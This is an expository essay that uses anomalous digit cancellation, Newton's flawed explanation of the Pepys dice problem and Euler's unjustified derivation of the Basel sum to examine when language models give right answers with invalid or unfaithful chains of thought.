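# What flawed proofs of true theorems suggest about models reasoning correctly with wrong traces

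## Correct answers, flawed arguments and three explanations

Anomalous cancellation is an arithmetic error that gives the right answer by an invalid step. For example, a pupil might simplify 16/64 to 1/4 by striking out the 6 in each number. The step is invalid because only common factors can be cancelled, and these 6s are digits, which stand for six units in 16 and six tens in 64.

The same step correctly turns 19/95 into 1/5, 26/65 into 2/5 and 49/98 into 4/8. These three and 16/64 are the only fractions below 1 with two digits above and two below for which it works, according to Weisstein's encyclopedia entry *Anomalous Cancellation*. On 13/35 it gives 1/5, which is wrong, since 1/5 is 7/35. If the digits are a, b and c, the fraction is (10a + b)/(10b + c), and striking out b leaves a/c. The two are equal only when (10a + b)c = a(10b + c), the base-ten case of an equation studied by Saha,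 Gupta and colleagues (2023) in *Characterising Solutions of Anomalous Cancellation*. Both sides come to 64 for 16/64, but they come to 65 and 35 for 13/35. Leaving out zeros, there are 360 fractions below 1 in which a two-digit numerator ends in the digit that begins a two-digit denominator, so a pupil who always cancels the shared digit will be right about one time in ninety. Saha and colleagues prove that in a prime base, such as base seven, the trick never works, apart from trivial cases like 11/11.

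Mathematicians have often published flawed proofs of statements that turned out to be true, and language models often give correct answers after written reasoning that does not support them. In both cases, the written argument may not show where the right answer came from. In his foreword to Ekhad's *Automated Generation of Anomalous Cancellations* (2017), Doron Zeilberger retells a story about Haim Shapira, who was teaching probability to engineering students when a problem came out at 16/64. Shapira cancelled the 6s to get 1/4, which is correct, and no student commented for more than a minute and a half. Shapira presumably knew the value of 16/64 already, but a pupil who cancels digits out of habit would have written the same thing.

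### Proofs and how they go wrong

A theorem is a mathematical statement that someone has proved. *Groundwork for a Fallibilist Account of Mathematics* (De Toffoli, 2021) defines a proof as a correct deductive argument from accepted premises that suitably trained people could follow. If the premises of a valid deductive argument are true, its conclusion must also be true, which is why one proof can settle a question about infinitely many numbers.

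Strictly speaking, a flawed proof is not a proof, but mathematicians use the word for both valid and flawed arguments. De Toffoli introduces the term "simil-proof" for an argument that looks like a proof to the relevant experts, whether or not it is one. She also allows small errors in a proof if any expert could fix them, since otherwise too much accepted mathematics would fail the definition.

An invalid argument doesn't settle whether its conclusion is true. Striking out the shared digit gives the right answer for 16/64, which is 1/4, but the wrong answer for 13/35, which is not 1/5. Knowing that someone used this method therefore reveals almost nothing about whether the result is right. A critic who uses 13/35 to discredit the 16/64 argument is refuting it by logical analogy, which means running the same argument on a case where its conclusion is false. This shows that the argument is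 invalid, but 16/64 is still 1/4. Concluding that a claim must be false because someone argued badly for it is itself a fallacy.

A flawed proof may contain a false step or a gap, and a reader should respond differently to each. A false step asserts something untrue, such as the rule that a digit shared by a fraction's numerator and denominator can always be cancelled. One counterexample is enough to refute it. A gap is a missing justification, and everything the proof does state may be true. Gaps also occur in arguments for true statements. Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, but a significant gap was found within months, and he needed a year of work with Richard Taylor to get round it. In 1929 Hellmuth Kneser found a gap in Max Dehn's 1910 argument for a lemma about surfaces in three-dimensional spaces, and by De Toffoli's account nobody published a proof until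 Christos Papakyriakopoulos did in 1957.

A missing premise is an assumption that an argument needs but does not state. *Are "Gap-Fillers" Missing Premisses?* (Grennan, 1994) discusses the textbook example "Elvis is a man, so Elvis is mortal", where the reader supplies the premise that all men are mortal. Grennan disputes this account, holding that the unstated sentence supports the inference but is not a premise of it. The cancellation of 16/64 can also be repaired by supplying a premise, since the step to 1/4 becomes valid once we add that 16 × 4 = 1 × 64. The same written work is therefore a false step if the pupil was applying a general rule about digits, but an argument with a missing premise if the pupil had checked the products first.

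The philosopher Don Fallis's classification of proof gaps has the same feature. As Hamami presents it in *Mathematical Rigor, Proof Gap and the Validity of Mathematical Inference*, an enthymematic gap occurs when the author has a full proof in mind but leaves some of it unstated, usually because readers can restore it. An untraversed gap occurs when the author never directly checked that some step follows. An inferential gap occurs when the sequence of statements the author has in mind is not a proof. All three depend on what the author thought or did, and a reader has only the paper.

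### What a model writes and what training rewards

A trace is the written reasoning that a person or a model gives with an answer. For a mathematician, it is the written argument. A language model produces text one small piece at a time, each depending on the text before it, and its trace is the reasoning it produces before or alongside the answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical example, in which the question is to find the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. The trace uses Pythagoras's theorem to find the missing third side, computing 25 + 144 = 169 and taking the square root to get 13, then adds 5 + 12 + 13 to get 30 cm.

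A flawed trace has at least one step that does not follow from the premises and the earlier steps, such as cancelling the 6s by the digit rule. A trace is not flawed in this sense just because it leaves out something obvious.

Unlike a published proof, a model's trace can be part of the calculation. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model can do only a limited amount of sequential work each time it produces a piece of text, and that writing down intermediate results lets later steps build on them. Long problems may therefore need the trace, while easy or familiar ones may not. The triangle with sides 5, 12 and 13 appears in many schoolbooks, for example, so a model could plausibly produce "30" with no working.

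Training often ignores the quality of a model's reasoning. Developers have a model attempt many problems with known answers, score each attempt, and adjust the model towards the attempts that scored well. An outcome reward is a score that depends only on whether the final answer is correct. In *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026), each output contains a reasoning process and a final prediction, and the reward is 1 if the prediction matches the known answer and 0 if it does not. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on this kind of training, summarizes the approach as "check the destination, skip the path". This approach is practical because a program can check the final answer, while people often cannot demonstrate the right reasoning.

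When the reward depends only on the final answer, an attempt that simplifies 16/64 by cancelling the 6s gets the same reward as one that divides the top and bottom by 16. Cancelling digits does badly over many fractions, so the reward does discourage unreliable methods. It does much less to discourage flawed written reasoning, because a model that reliably reached correct answers through steps it didn't write down would get the same reward even if the reasoning it wrote was nonsense.

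### Four combinations

An answer can be right or wrong and the trace above it valid or invalid, which gives four cases.

| | Valid trace | Invalid trace |
|---|---|---|
| **Right answer** | The triangle's third side worked out as 13, perimeter 30 | 16/64 "cancelled" to 1/4 |
| **Wrong answer** | Correct algebra on a misread question, with 12 cm taken as the longest side | 13/35 "cancelled" to 1/5 |

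In the lower left case, a valid argument leads to a wrong answer. This can happen because validity guarantees a true conclusion only when the premises are true. *TRACE* (2026), a method for scoring how well a model argues, uses a similar grid. Its list of well-argued wrong answers includes cases where the model carries a false premise through logically valid steps, misunderstands the question or relies on outdated facts. Some models also reason to the correct option and then select another.

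This section covers the upper right case, a right answer with an invalid trace. An annotator who reads such a trace can see that the argument did not justify the answer, but not whether some sounder process produced it. It is therefore premature to label an output a "lucky guess" because it reaches the correct answer by wrong or irrelevant reasoning, as the annotation scheme of *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) does.

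### What produced the answer, and how the trace relates to it

Three explanations come up again and again for a right answer with a flawed trace.

Luck is a correct answer from a process that would usually fail on similar problems. Someone who habitually cancels matching digits is lucky with 16/64. Someone who confuses perimeter with area is lucky when asked for the triangle's perimeter, because 5 × 12 / 2 gives 30, the right number. The same mistake gives 6 for a triangle with legs 3 and 4, whose perimeter is 12. Luck is more likely when a question has few possible answers, and random guessing gets about half of true/false questions right. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways* (2025) compares question formats and finds that models sometimes take incorrect steps but still choose the correct answer on true/false and multiple-choice questions. For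 one model, Gemma, on one set of true/false questions, about 96% of the outputs with any error followed this pattern.

Tacit reasoning is sound processing that produces the answer but does not appear in the trace. A pupil might see at once that 16 goes into 64 four times but write down different steps. Barez and colleagues describe what may be the counterpart in models, which they call "silent error correction". In their illustration, a model calculates a triangle's hypotenuse as 16 and never retracts it, but in the next line adds "the hypotenuse length of 13" to the other two sides and gets the correct perimeter. The written steps would have given 33, so the 13 did not come from them.

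Post-hoc rationalization is composing an argument to support an answer already reached in another way. The pupil already knows the answer is 1/4 and strikes out the 6s because the teacher wants to see working and this looks like working.

These explanations answer two different questions, so they do not all compete. Luck and tacit reasoning are claims about what produced the answer. Recall could also have produced it, since the pupil may remember 16/64 from last week's exercise sheet, and a model's training text may have included the problem and its answer. Nwadike and colleagues define memorization as close to word-for-word retrieval that typically survives only small changes of wording. It differs from luck because it is dependable on the remembered problem, and from reasoning because it is little help with a new one. Rationalization is a claim about how the trace relates to whatever produced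 the answer. The trace may describe that process, describe it poorly, or justify the answer after the fact.

A single case can be both tacit reasoning and rationalization, as with the pupil who divides by 16 mentally and then strikes out the 6s for the teacher. The pupil who remembers the answer from the exercise sheet and then strikes out the 6s is rationalizing a recalled answer. Luck and rationalization can also occur together. On the true/false questions, models sometimes guessed correctly first and produced their reasoning afterwards. The habitual canceller is lucky but not rationalizing, since cancelling the 6s is how that pupil got the answer. The trace of the model that wrote 16 and used 13 looks more like a poor description than a justification. The model may have done a calculation it didn't write down, or simply recalled a famous triangle. Barez and colleagues say that models often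 draw on memorized knowledge in such cases.

### Validity and faithfulness

An argument is valid if each step follows, and a trace is faithful to the degree that it describes the process that produced the answer. The habitual canceller's trace is invalid but faithful. It accurately describes a bad method, so a teacher who reads it learns exactly what to correct.

The opposite mismatch, a valid trace that is unfaithful, is harder to spot because the trace contains no errors. Suppose a model recalls that the answer to the triangle question is 30 and then writes out the derivation through 169 and 13, with every line correct, even though the answer didn't depend on any of them. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes reasoning as faithful when the question influences the answer through the trace, and unfaithful when a shortcut runs directly from the question to the answer.

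One way to look for the shortcut is to cut the trace off early and see whether the model already favours the same answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, did this before and after training Qwen2.5-3B with an outcome reward on 40 kinds of task. On 19 of them, the answer depended less on the trace after training. By the end, 18 tasks scored below 0.1 on their measure of dependence, where zero means that cutting the trace makes no difference. Dependence rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy had improved by more than 50 points. The study's models had at most 7 billion parameters, and larger models on harder problems may well need their traces more.

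Researchers disagree about how to define faithfulness. Barez and colleagues list sound reasoning among its conditions, but say the condition is not strict because a model can itself reason incorrectly. Leaving soundness out of the definition is cleaner, because otherwise an accurate record of a model's mistake would count as unfaithful. *Lie to Me* (2026), reviewing earlier work, also notes that different measures of faithfulness give divergent results on the same data, so a finding that a trace is unfaithful means little until one knows which test it failed.

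## Newton's answer to Pepys, 1693: a sound calculation and an unsound explanation

In November 1693 Samuel Pepys asked Isaac Newton which of three dice bets was the easiest to win. Newton picked the right one and defended it with a correct calculation and a short but incorrect explanation. His letters therefore contain both a sound trace and a flawed one for the same answer, written within a month.

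People now remember Pepys for his diary, but Newton knew him as a former Secretary of the Admiralty and President of the Royal Society. Pepys was writing on behalf of a Mr Smith, a writing master at Christ's Hospital, a school. The three bets were to throw:

- at least one six with 6 dice
- at least two sixes with 12 dice
- at least three sixes with 18 dice

Smith's question left out the words "at least". Newton added them in his first reply, so a player who throws more sixes than he needs also wins. Pepys agreed with this reading and guessed that the third bet was the best. *Samuel Pepys, Isaac Newton, and Probability* (Rubin and Schell, 1960) reprints the exchange.

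### The calculation

Newton counted the ways the dice can fall. Each die has six faces, so six dice can fall in 6⁶ = 46,656 equally likely ways. Five faces on each die are not sixes, so 5⁶ = 15,625 of those ways contain no six. The other 31,031 contain at least one, so the chance of winning the first bet is 31,031/46,656, or 0.665.

With twelve dice, a player loses by throwing no sixes or exactly one. There are 5¹² = 244,140,625 ways to throw none. To throw exactly one, any of the twelve dice can show the six while the other eleven show something else, which gives 12 × 5¹¹ = 585,937,500 ways. Subtracting both from the 6¹² = 2,176,782,336 possible throws leaves 1,346,704,211 winning throws, a chance of 0.619.

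For eighteen dice, the calculation must also subtract the ways of throwing exactly two sixes. Newton explained the method but gave no figure, telling Pepys only that the value would be "still less". George Tollet, a friend of Pepys, later did the full calculation. The chance is 0.597.

Stigler (2006), in *Isaac Newton as a Probabilist*, calls this enumeration "elegant and flawless". Chaundy and Bullard proved in 1960 that the ordering extends beyond Pepys's three bets. With *ka* dice of *a* faces each, the chance of throwing a chosen face at least *k* times always falls as *k* grows. *Optimizing stakes in simultaneous bets* (2020) restates the theorem. For ordinary dice the chance falls towards one half, according to MathWorld's *Newton-Pepys Problem*, which also gives a 1996 formula by Zeilberger. The formula makes the fall easy to see because it is 1 minus a sum of positive terms, and each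 larger bet adds another term.

### The explanation

Newton's first letter, of 26 November, argues without any calculation that the first player, A, must have the easiest task. Newton writes that A "has all the chances of sixes on his dyes", meaning that any six he throws will win him the bet, while B gets nothing for a single six and C gets nothing for one or two.

Newton describes the rules correctly. But he never mentions how likely a six is, so if his reasoning worked for fair dice, it would also work for dice weighted towards six. Stigler points out that it doesn't, using Franklin Evans's 1961 figures for dice that show a six one time in four. With those dice, the second bet is better than the first. The same method gives the third bet a 0.865 chance of winning, so the order of all three bets reverses.

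| Bet | Fair dice (chance of a six 1/6) | Weighted dice (chance of a six 1/4) |
|---|---|---|
| At least one six with 6 dice | 0.665 | 0.822 |
| At least two sixes with 12 dice | 0.619 | 0.842 |
| At least three sixes with 18 dice | 0.597 | 0.865 |

The weighting doesn't have to be that heavy. The first two bets are level when the chance of a six is about 0.216.

The order changes because a player with the weighted dice can roll somewhat fewer sixes than average and still win, and a large shortfall is less likely with more dice. With fair dice, the number of sixes each bet requires is exactly the average, which is one for 6 dice, two for 12 and three for 18. With the weighted dice, the averages rise to 1.5, 3 and 4.5, but the bets still require only one, two and three.

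This can't happen with fair dice. Stigler shows that the chance of rolling at least the average number of sixes is then roughly one half plus 0.4 times the chance of rolling exactly that number. An exact match becomes less likely as the number of dice grows, because the results spread over more possible totals. This rule gives 0.67, 0.62 and 0.60 for the three bets, very close to the true values. Stigler argues that any correct explanation has to use the fact that one, two and three are the average numbers of sixes in those bets, and Newton's doesn't.

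### "A six" and "at least one six"

Pepys was still puzzled after seeing the calculation. On 21 December he asked whether, if half of B's dice were painted green and half blue, each set of six would be as likely to turn up a six as A's set. Newton replied two days later with a longer version of his explanation. He called the first player Peter and the second James, and treated James's twelve dice as two throws of six. If Peter throws a six in four throws out of eight, he wins four times. James, with equal luck, may throw a six in eight throws out of sixteen and still win nothing, because each pair of throws may contain only one six.

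Stigler found the error here. In November Newton had specified that "a six" meant at least one six, but here he reasons as if a successful throw contained exactly one. His example is possible, but if each of James's eight pairs of throws includes one successful throw, and that throw contains two sixes, James wins all eight of his games while Peter wins four. With the same "equal luck", James could win every game or none.

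Splitting James's chance into two parts shows how much the slip matters. He can win by throwing at least one six in each half, with probability 0.665 × 0.665 = 0.442. He can also win by throwing two or more in one half and none in the other, with probability 0.176. Together these make 0.619, allowing for rounding. Newton's explanation leaves out the second way of winning. Without it James would always be worse off than Peter, whatever the dice, because a chance below 1 gets smaller when multiplied by itself.

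Once we include the omitted case, the answer depends on the dice. For fair dice, adding 0.176 to 0.442 still gives a total below Peter's 0.665. For the weighted dice, adding 0.166 to 0.676 gives 0.842, which is above Peter's 0.822. Stigler concludes that repairing Newton's argument would take as much work as the enumeration itself.

### Refutation by logical analogy

The weighted dice refute Newton's explanation in the same way that 13/35 refutes the cancelling of digits. An argument's validity depends on its form, so if one argument is valid, every argument of the same form is valid too. To refute an argument, it is therefore enough to find another of the same form with true premises and a plainly false conclusion.

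Lander University's logic notes give an everyday example. A psychologist argues that some procrastinators are lazy and no self-actualized people are lazy, so some self-actualized people are not procrastinators. The argument is invalid, though it sounds reasonable. It has the same form as arguing that some animals are cats and no dogs are cats, so some dogs are not animals.

Newton's premises are that A needs one six to win, B needs two and C needs three. These remain true when the dice are weighted, but the conclusion that A has the easiest task becomes false. The premises therefore don't establish the conclusion for fair dice either, even though it is true for them.

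The philosopher Richard Davies reasonably objects, in *Can we have a Theory of Fallacies?* (2012), that refutation by analogy is insecure because an argument has no single form. Described loosely enough, every argument has the form "something, therefore something". "Paris is in France, therefore Moscow is in Spain" has that form and is invalid, so by that standard every argument would be invalid. The critic has to decide which features of an argument to keep in the analogy, and may leave out a premise that the speaker took for granted.

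A defender of Newton could say that he too left a premise unstated, namely that the dice are fair. Everyone in the correspondence was talking about ordinary dice, and weighted dice violate that premise. Adding it makes the argument valid, since fair dice guarantee that the first bet is best. But Davies himself notes that we can make any argument valid by adding "if the premises are true, so is the conclusion". For 16/64, the missing premise was a multiplication that a pupil could check in seconds. Here, a reader who grants that the dice are fair still has to count to get from Newton's remarks to his conclusion, because none of those remarks uses the fact that the dice are fair.

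Stigler considers a more generous reading, in which Newton's word "expectation" means the average number of sixes, which would supply the fact his explanation needs. The story of Peter and James is strong evidence against this reading, because Newton didn't mention the averages there even though he had every reason to.

Newton wrote that A's task is the easiest and gave his explanation as the reason, which is a stronger claim than a rule of thumb. Stigler reads it as an appeal to dominance, the idea that every possible sequence of throws treats Peter at least as well as James, and one exception is enough to refute that. An analogy is less decisive against an argument that claims only to make its conclusion likely, as Pima Open's *Analogical Reasoning* explains, so it would count for less if Newton had offered only a rule of thumb.

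### Which came first?

If Newton calculated the answer and then made up a reason for it, the explanation is a post-hoc rationalization. If he thought of the reason first and the calculation later confirmed the answer, he started with a bad argument for a correct conclusion. In the letters, the explanation comes first, since he gave it on 26 November and sent the calculation on 16 December.

The calculation seems to be older than that, judging by the November letter. In it, Newton writes that A's advantage "appears by an easy computation", then gives his reason and offers to send the computation if Pepys wants it. Pepys replied on 9 December that he couldn't see the force of the reason and would have liked to look at the computation. Newton then sent what he called "the computation upon which this answer is grounded".

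In the first letter, Newton also discussed a different game that Smith had described, in which A throws until he gets a six and B then throws the same number of times. Newton had worked out a small version with one die against two, and found that A had the advantage. He would not say whether this held for six dice against twelve, because he had not computed it and "the number of dyes may alter the proportion of the chances considerably". His caution is another reason to think he had probably computed the case he was sure of. Oddly, he saw that the number of dice could matter in Smith's game, but then ignored it in his own explanation.

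So the answer probably rested on the calculation, but we can't tell from the letters how Newton reasoned before 26 November. An "easy computation" might be one he had finished, or one he had only sketched but could see how to do. He may have thought of the argument first, believed it, and then checked the result. He said the answer was "grounded" on the computation only after Pepys had asked to see it.

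Newton certainly wrote the December explanation after he had the numbers, and he refers Pepys back to them for the size of A's advantage. But the explanation expands an idea from his first letter, so we can't tell from its date when the idea came to him. Even if the explanation was a rationalization, Newton may have been sincere. Stigler thinks that Newton was trying for a "eureka" proof, one that makes the answer obvious at a glance, and that he fooled himself.

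We can be more confident that Newton's answer wasn't luck, at least if it came from his calculation, because his method also works for other dice. For fair four-sided dice, replacing 6 and 5 in his table with 4 and 3 gives 0.822 for the first bet and 0.842 for the second, which correctly reverses their order. His explanation would still imply that the first bet is better. Anyone who judged Newton's grasp of the problem by his explanation alone would have badly underrated him, much as they might underrate a language model that adds correctly but misdescribes how it did so.

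### Why readers missed the error

Stigler's paper appeared 313 years after the letters, and he could find no earlier writer who had noticed the mistake. The argument received less scrutiny than that gap suggests, because few people knew of the letters until several authors republished them between 1958 and 1960, though some were in print by 1825. A number of statisticians and historians then discussed the problem. In a commentary in the 1960 reprint, Schell praised Newton's care over the wording of the question and did not object to his explanation. Evans's figures for weighted dice came out in the same journal a year later, so the counterexample was available for 45 years before Stigler used it against the explanation.

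He suggests three reasons, and thinks each probably held for at least one reader. Some may have read the letters superficially, without working through the old-fashioned language of an argument that pointed in the right direction. Others may have found the passage unclear but accepted it because Newton wrote it and his calculation showed that he understood the problem. A few may have seen that the argument was unsatisfactory but hesitated to accuse Newton of an error when his numbers were right.

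These are guesses, since Stigler has no testimony from the readers. In all three, the correct answer helps keep readers from questioning the argument, and it can sway reviewers who know that a result is right in the same way. Pepys was different because he had expected the third bet to win and was about to stake £10 on it. He told Newton that he couldn't follow the reason and asked for the calculation.

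## Euler's sum of reciprocal squares: whether he knew the answer before he could prove it

Newton had a correct calculation for his dice and added a bad explanation. When Leonhard Euler announced in 1735 that

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6,

he had no correct derivation at all. He had treated an infinite series as if it were a polynomial, a step that gives absurd results in other cases. The formula is true, and Euler was confident of it for years before he had a proof. Whether he knew it in those years depends on what else he had to go on, and on what knowledge requires.

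### Twenty decimals and no formula

The infinite series adds the reciprocals of the square numbers. Pietro Mengoli, a professor in Bologna, asked for its sum in 1650. Jakob Bernoulli of Basel, who had summed several other infinite series, failed with this one and appealed for help. Mathematicians came to call finding the sum the Basel problem.

Even a good approximation was hard to get. Stopping after N terms leaves an error of about 1/N, so six correct decimals would take a million terms, as Varadarajan (2007) points out in *Euler and His Work on Infinite Series*. In 1731 Euler rewrote the sum in a form whose terms shrink much faster, and got 1.644934. A more general method then gave him twenty decimals, 1.64493406684822643647, probably before 1734 according to Ayoub (1974) in *Euler and the Zeta Function*. He still had no exact expression for the sum.

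### The derivation

A polynomial is a finite sum of multiples of powers of x, and its roots are the values of x that make it zero. If a polynomial equals 1 at x = 0, its roots determine it completely, counting any repeated ones. For example, the one with roots 1, −1, 2 and −2 is

(1 − x)(1 + x)(1 − x/2)(1 + x/2) = (1 − x²)(1 − x²/4).

Multiplying this out gives 1 − (1 + 1/4)x² + x⁴/4. The coefficient of x² is minus the sum of 1 and 1/4, which are the reciprocals of the squares of the positive roots.

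Euler applied the same rule to the sine function. For an angle x in radians, sin x = x − x³/6 + x⁵/120 − …, and dividing by x gives

sin x / x = 1 − x²/6 + x⁴/120 − …

This series equals 1 at x = 0. It is zero wherever the sine is zero, apart from x = 0 itself, so its roots are π, −π, 2π, −2π and so on. Euler therefore wrote it as a product with one factor for each pair of roots:

sin x / x = (1 − x²/π²)(1 − x²/4π²)(1 − x²/9π²)…

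Multiplying out the right-hand side gives an x² coefficient of −(1/π² + 1/(4π²) + 1/(9π²) + …). The coefficient on the left is −1/6. Setting the two equal and multiplying by −π² gives 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6.

In *On the sums of series of reciprocals*, Euler reaches the result twice, first from the equation sin x = 1 and then by the shorter route above. Comparing the coefficients of higher powers of x gave him further sums, all of them correct. The reciprocals of the fourth powers add up to π⁴/90, and he continued as far as the twelfth powers, whose reciprocals add up to 691π¹²/638,512,875.

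### The unjustified step

Euler assumed without justification that the infinite series equals the product built from its roots. In his chapter *Generalization, Specialization, Analogy*, the mathematician George Pólya calls this step "an outright fallacy" in strict logic, because Euler applied a rule for algebraic equations to an equation that is not algebraic.

The rule holds for polynomials because a polynomial with no real or complex roots is constant, so dividing out a factor for every root leaves only a number. An infinite series can have no roots and still not be constant. For example, e^(x²) = 1 + x² + x⁴/2 + … is never zero.

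We can therefore multiply sin x / x by e^(x²) without adding or removing a root. The new function also equals 1 at x = 0, so Euler's rule would turn it into exactly the same product as before. But its series begins

(1 + x² + …)(1 − x²/6 + …) = 1 + (5/6)x² + …

Comparing coefficients now gives −(1/π²)(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) = 5/6, so the sum of the reciprocal squares would be −5π²/6, or about −8.2, which is impossible because every term is positive. This refutes Euler's argument by logical analogy, as the weighted dice do in Newton's case, but it doesn't show that π²/6 is wrong.

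Historians disagree about whether anyone saw this problem at the time. Sandifer (2004), in *Basel Problem with Integrals*, makes the same point with e^x instead of e^(x²) and thinks the objection is modern. Varadarajan lists it among the most important objections to Euler's derivations, and he says Euler knew about many of them. Euler himself described different objections. In *Another dissertation arising from the sums of series of powers* (1743), he recalled worrying that the sine equation might have imaginary roots he had missed, and he reported that Daniel Bernoulli and Gabriel Cramer had similar doubts. Proving that there are no other roots would not by itself answer the objection from e^(x²), because that factor adds no roots. Bernoulli's more general complaint, that one cannot calculate with infinite series as one does with polynomials, does cover it.

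### What else Euler had

Euler tested the method on series whose sums he already knew. The equation sin x = 1 has the roots π/2, −3π/2, 5π/2 and so on, each counted twice. Comparing the coefficients of x gives 1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − 1/7 + … = π/4, which Leibniz had found long before. Euler called this "a great confirmation" and wrote that it should remove any doubt about the method's other results. Setting the sine equal to 1/√2 gave him another known series, which he credited to Newton.

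The agreement with Leibniz was weaker evidence than Euler's remark suggests. If we multiply 1 − sin x by e^(x²), the coefficient of x does not change, so the faulty rule still gives Leibniz's series correctly. But the coefficient of x² does change, and the rule then gives −π²/8 for the sum of the reciprocals of the odd squares, which is really π²/8. By 1743 Euler had made a similar point, that the agreement with Leibniz showed only that any imaginary roots must cancel out in that particular sum.

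His numerical value was a much better test. Multiplying it by six and taking the square root gives 3.141592653589793238, which is π to eighteen decimals. If Euler had compared his number with ten million simple expressions in π, spread evenly between 1 and 2, the chance of any agreeing to eighteen decimals by accident would have been about one in a hundred billion. He also compared the sums of reciprocal higher powers with his earlier approximations, and they agreed too.

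Euler reports one failure in the 1743 paper. When he tried a similar method with an arc of an ellipse instead of a circle, it gave no sums that could be true. He suspected that the ellipse equation had imaginary roots, perhaps infinitely many. So he knew his way of reasoning could go wrong, and he says this strengthened his doubts about the sine until the other checks reassured him.

Euler's trace is probably faithful as well as flawed, meaning that he did find the answer by the derivation he published. Daniel Bernoulli thought Euler must have found it "a posteriori", by working back from the number. If Bernoulli was right, Euler noticed that six times his decimal was π² and then composed an argument to fit, and the derivation was a post-hoc rationalization. But Euler promises in his paper to set everything out "in the order in which I have made use of it", and says that he found the sum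 for fourth powers by following the same steps again. It is also hard to see how anyone could have worked out the fraction 691/638,512,875 from a decimal. Euler resembles a pupil who really does simplify fractions by cancelling digits, except that cancelling digits usually fails and Euler's method gave the right answer for every even power he tried.

### How the argument became a proof

In 1741 Euler wrote a paper with a different solution, which Sandifer works through and which uses no infinite product. If s is the angle whose sine is x, then the integral of s from 0 to π/2 is π²/8. Euler wrote the same integral in terms of x, expanded it as a series and integrated term by term, which gave 1 + 1/9 + 1/25 + …, the sum of the reciprocals of the odd squares. The reciprocals of the even squares make up a quarter of the full sum, because each even square is four times an earlier square. The odd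 squares therefore account for three quarters, so the full sum is 4/3 × π²/8 = π²/6. Sandifer says that filling in a few routine steps would bring this proof up to modern standards.

The 1743 paper defends the product itself. Euler started from the polynomial

((1 + ix/n)ⁿ − (1 − ix/n)ⁿ) / 2ix,

where i is the square root of −1. (This is Varadarajan's notation.) As n grows, the polynomial approaches sin x / x. Because it is a polynomial, Euler could factor it legitimately for any finite n, and as n grows the factors approach 1 − x²/π², 1 − x²/4π² and so on. He concluded that the product of the factors approaches the product of their limits.

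That last step needs a justification, which he did not give. In the product (1 + x²/n)ⁿ, for example, every factor approaches 1 as n grows, but the product approaches e^(x²). This is the kind of extra factor that spoils the 1735 argument. It doesn't arise with the sine because, for real x, the factor for the k-th pair of roots differs from 1 by at most x²/k²π², and these differences have a finite sum. Varadarajan writes that a modern argument would add only an estimate of this kind. So the 1743 proof is incomplete, whereas the 1735 argument relied on a false rule. Sandifer is more critical of the 1743 paper and thinks Euler "never got very far with clearing the fog".

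Karl Weierstrass and Jacques Hadamard developed a general theory in the nineteenth century, and Harvard's *Math 22a Fall 2018* (2018) cites their theorems as the justification for Euler's step. These theorems allow the product for a function like sin x / x, which takes the same value at x and −x and grows no faster than an exponential, even when x is complex. They don't allow it for e^(x²)·sin x / x, which grows too fast.

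### Gettier's problem

In UCLA lecture slides, Varadarajan writes that Euler persevered for ten years "knowing he was right". Philosophers once commonly defined knowledge as justified true belief. Euler believed the formula and it was true, so by that definition he knew it if his belief was justified.

Edmund Gettier argued in 1963 that justified true belief is not enough for knowledge. In one of his examples, Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get a certain job and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket. He infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith himself will get the job, and he happens to have ten coins in his pocket too. His belief is true and he has good reasons for it, but most philosophers agree that he doesn't know it, because his reasons have nothing to do with what makes it true.

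One early repair was to add that knowledge must not rest on a false lemma, or intermediate claim. Michael Clark proposed a version of this condition in 1963, and Gilbert Harman later developed it. It rules out Smith's case, because he relied on the false claim that Jones would get the job. Whether it rules out Euler's depends on how we state his lemma. The general rule that such a series equals the product built from its roots is false, so if Euler relied on it, he did not know the result. If he relied only on the claim that sin x / x equals its product, his lemma was true. The cancelling of 16/64 raised the same difficulty. Euler's wording suggests the general rule, since he says the comparison of coefficients is evident "from the nature of equations". But after the ellipse he can hardly have trusted the rule everywhere.

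The condition may also be too strict. In an example Ted Warfield published in 2005, a speaker counts 53 people at his talk and concludes that his 100 handouts will be enough. One person changed seats and he counted that person twice, so there are really 52. He still seems to know that he has enough handouts. In a similar case Peter Klein gave in 2008, a man believes that his secretary told him on Friday about an appointment on Monday, and infers that he has one. She told him on Thursday, but he still knows about the appointment.

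Warfield's speaker is safe from a miscount because he would have enough handouts for 52 people or for 90. Euler's formula is exact, so any error in the value, however small, would make it false. If sin x / x were really its product multiplied by e^(cx²), for some tiny nonzero c, the sum would differ from π²/6 by cπ². Euler's derivation alone could not rule this out. His numerical check to twenty decimals could, but only for c larger than about 10⁻²⁰.

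Klein's explanation of his own case fits Euler better. The man's false belief about Friday implies the true belief that his secretary told him about the appointment, and his evidence supports that true belief well enough to justify his conclusion. Euler's false rule likewise implies a true claim about the sine. When he first wrote the product down, his evidence for that claim was little more than an analogy with polynomials. After he compared the product's consequences with Leibniz's series and his own decimal calculations, he had strong evidence for the claim about the sine, though not for the general rule.

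### Having evidence and relying on it

A person can have good evidence for a belief and hold it for a bad reason. A juror might hear conclusive testimony against a defendant but believe he is guilty only because of his accent. Philosophers say that the juror's belief is not based on the evidence, and many conclude that he doesn't know the defendant is guilty, though he could have. Euler would have been like the juror if he had computed his decimals, ignored them and believed the sum was π²/6 only because of the product.

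Euler doesn't seem to have relied on the derivation alone. He reported the numerical agreement near the start of the 1735 paper, before the derivation, and offered Leibniz's series as a check for readers who might distrust the method. In 1743 he wrote that he had had no demonstration at first and that the checks had reassured him. He was answering critics, so this later account may be tidier than the truth, but it agrees with the earlier paper. Neither source shows how long he believed the formula before making the comparison, though it need not have been long, since he already had the decimals.

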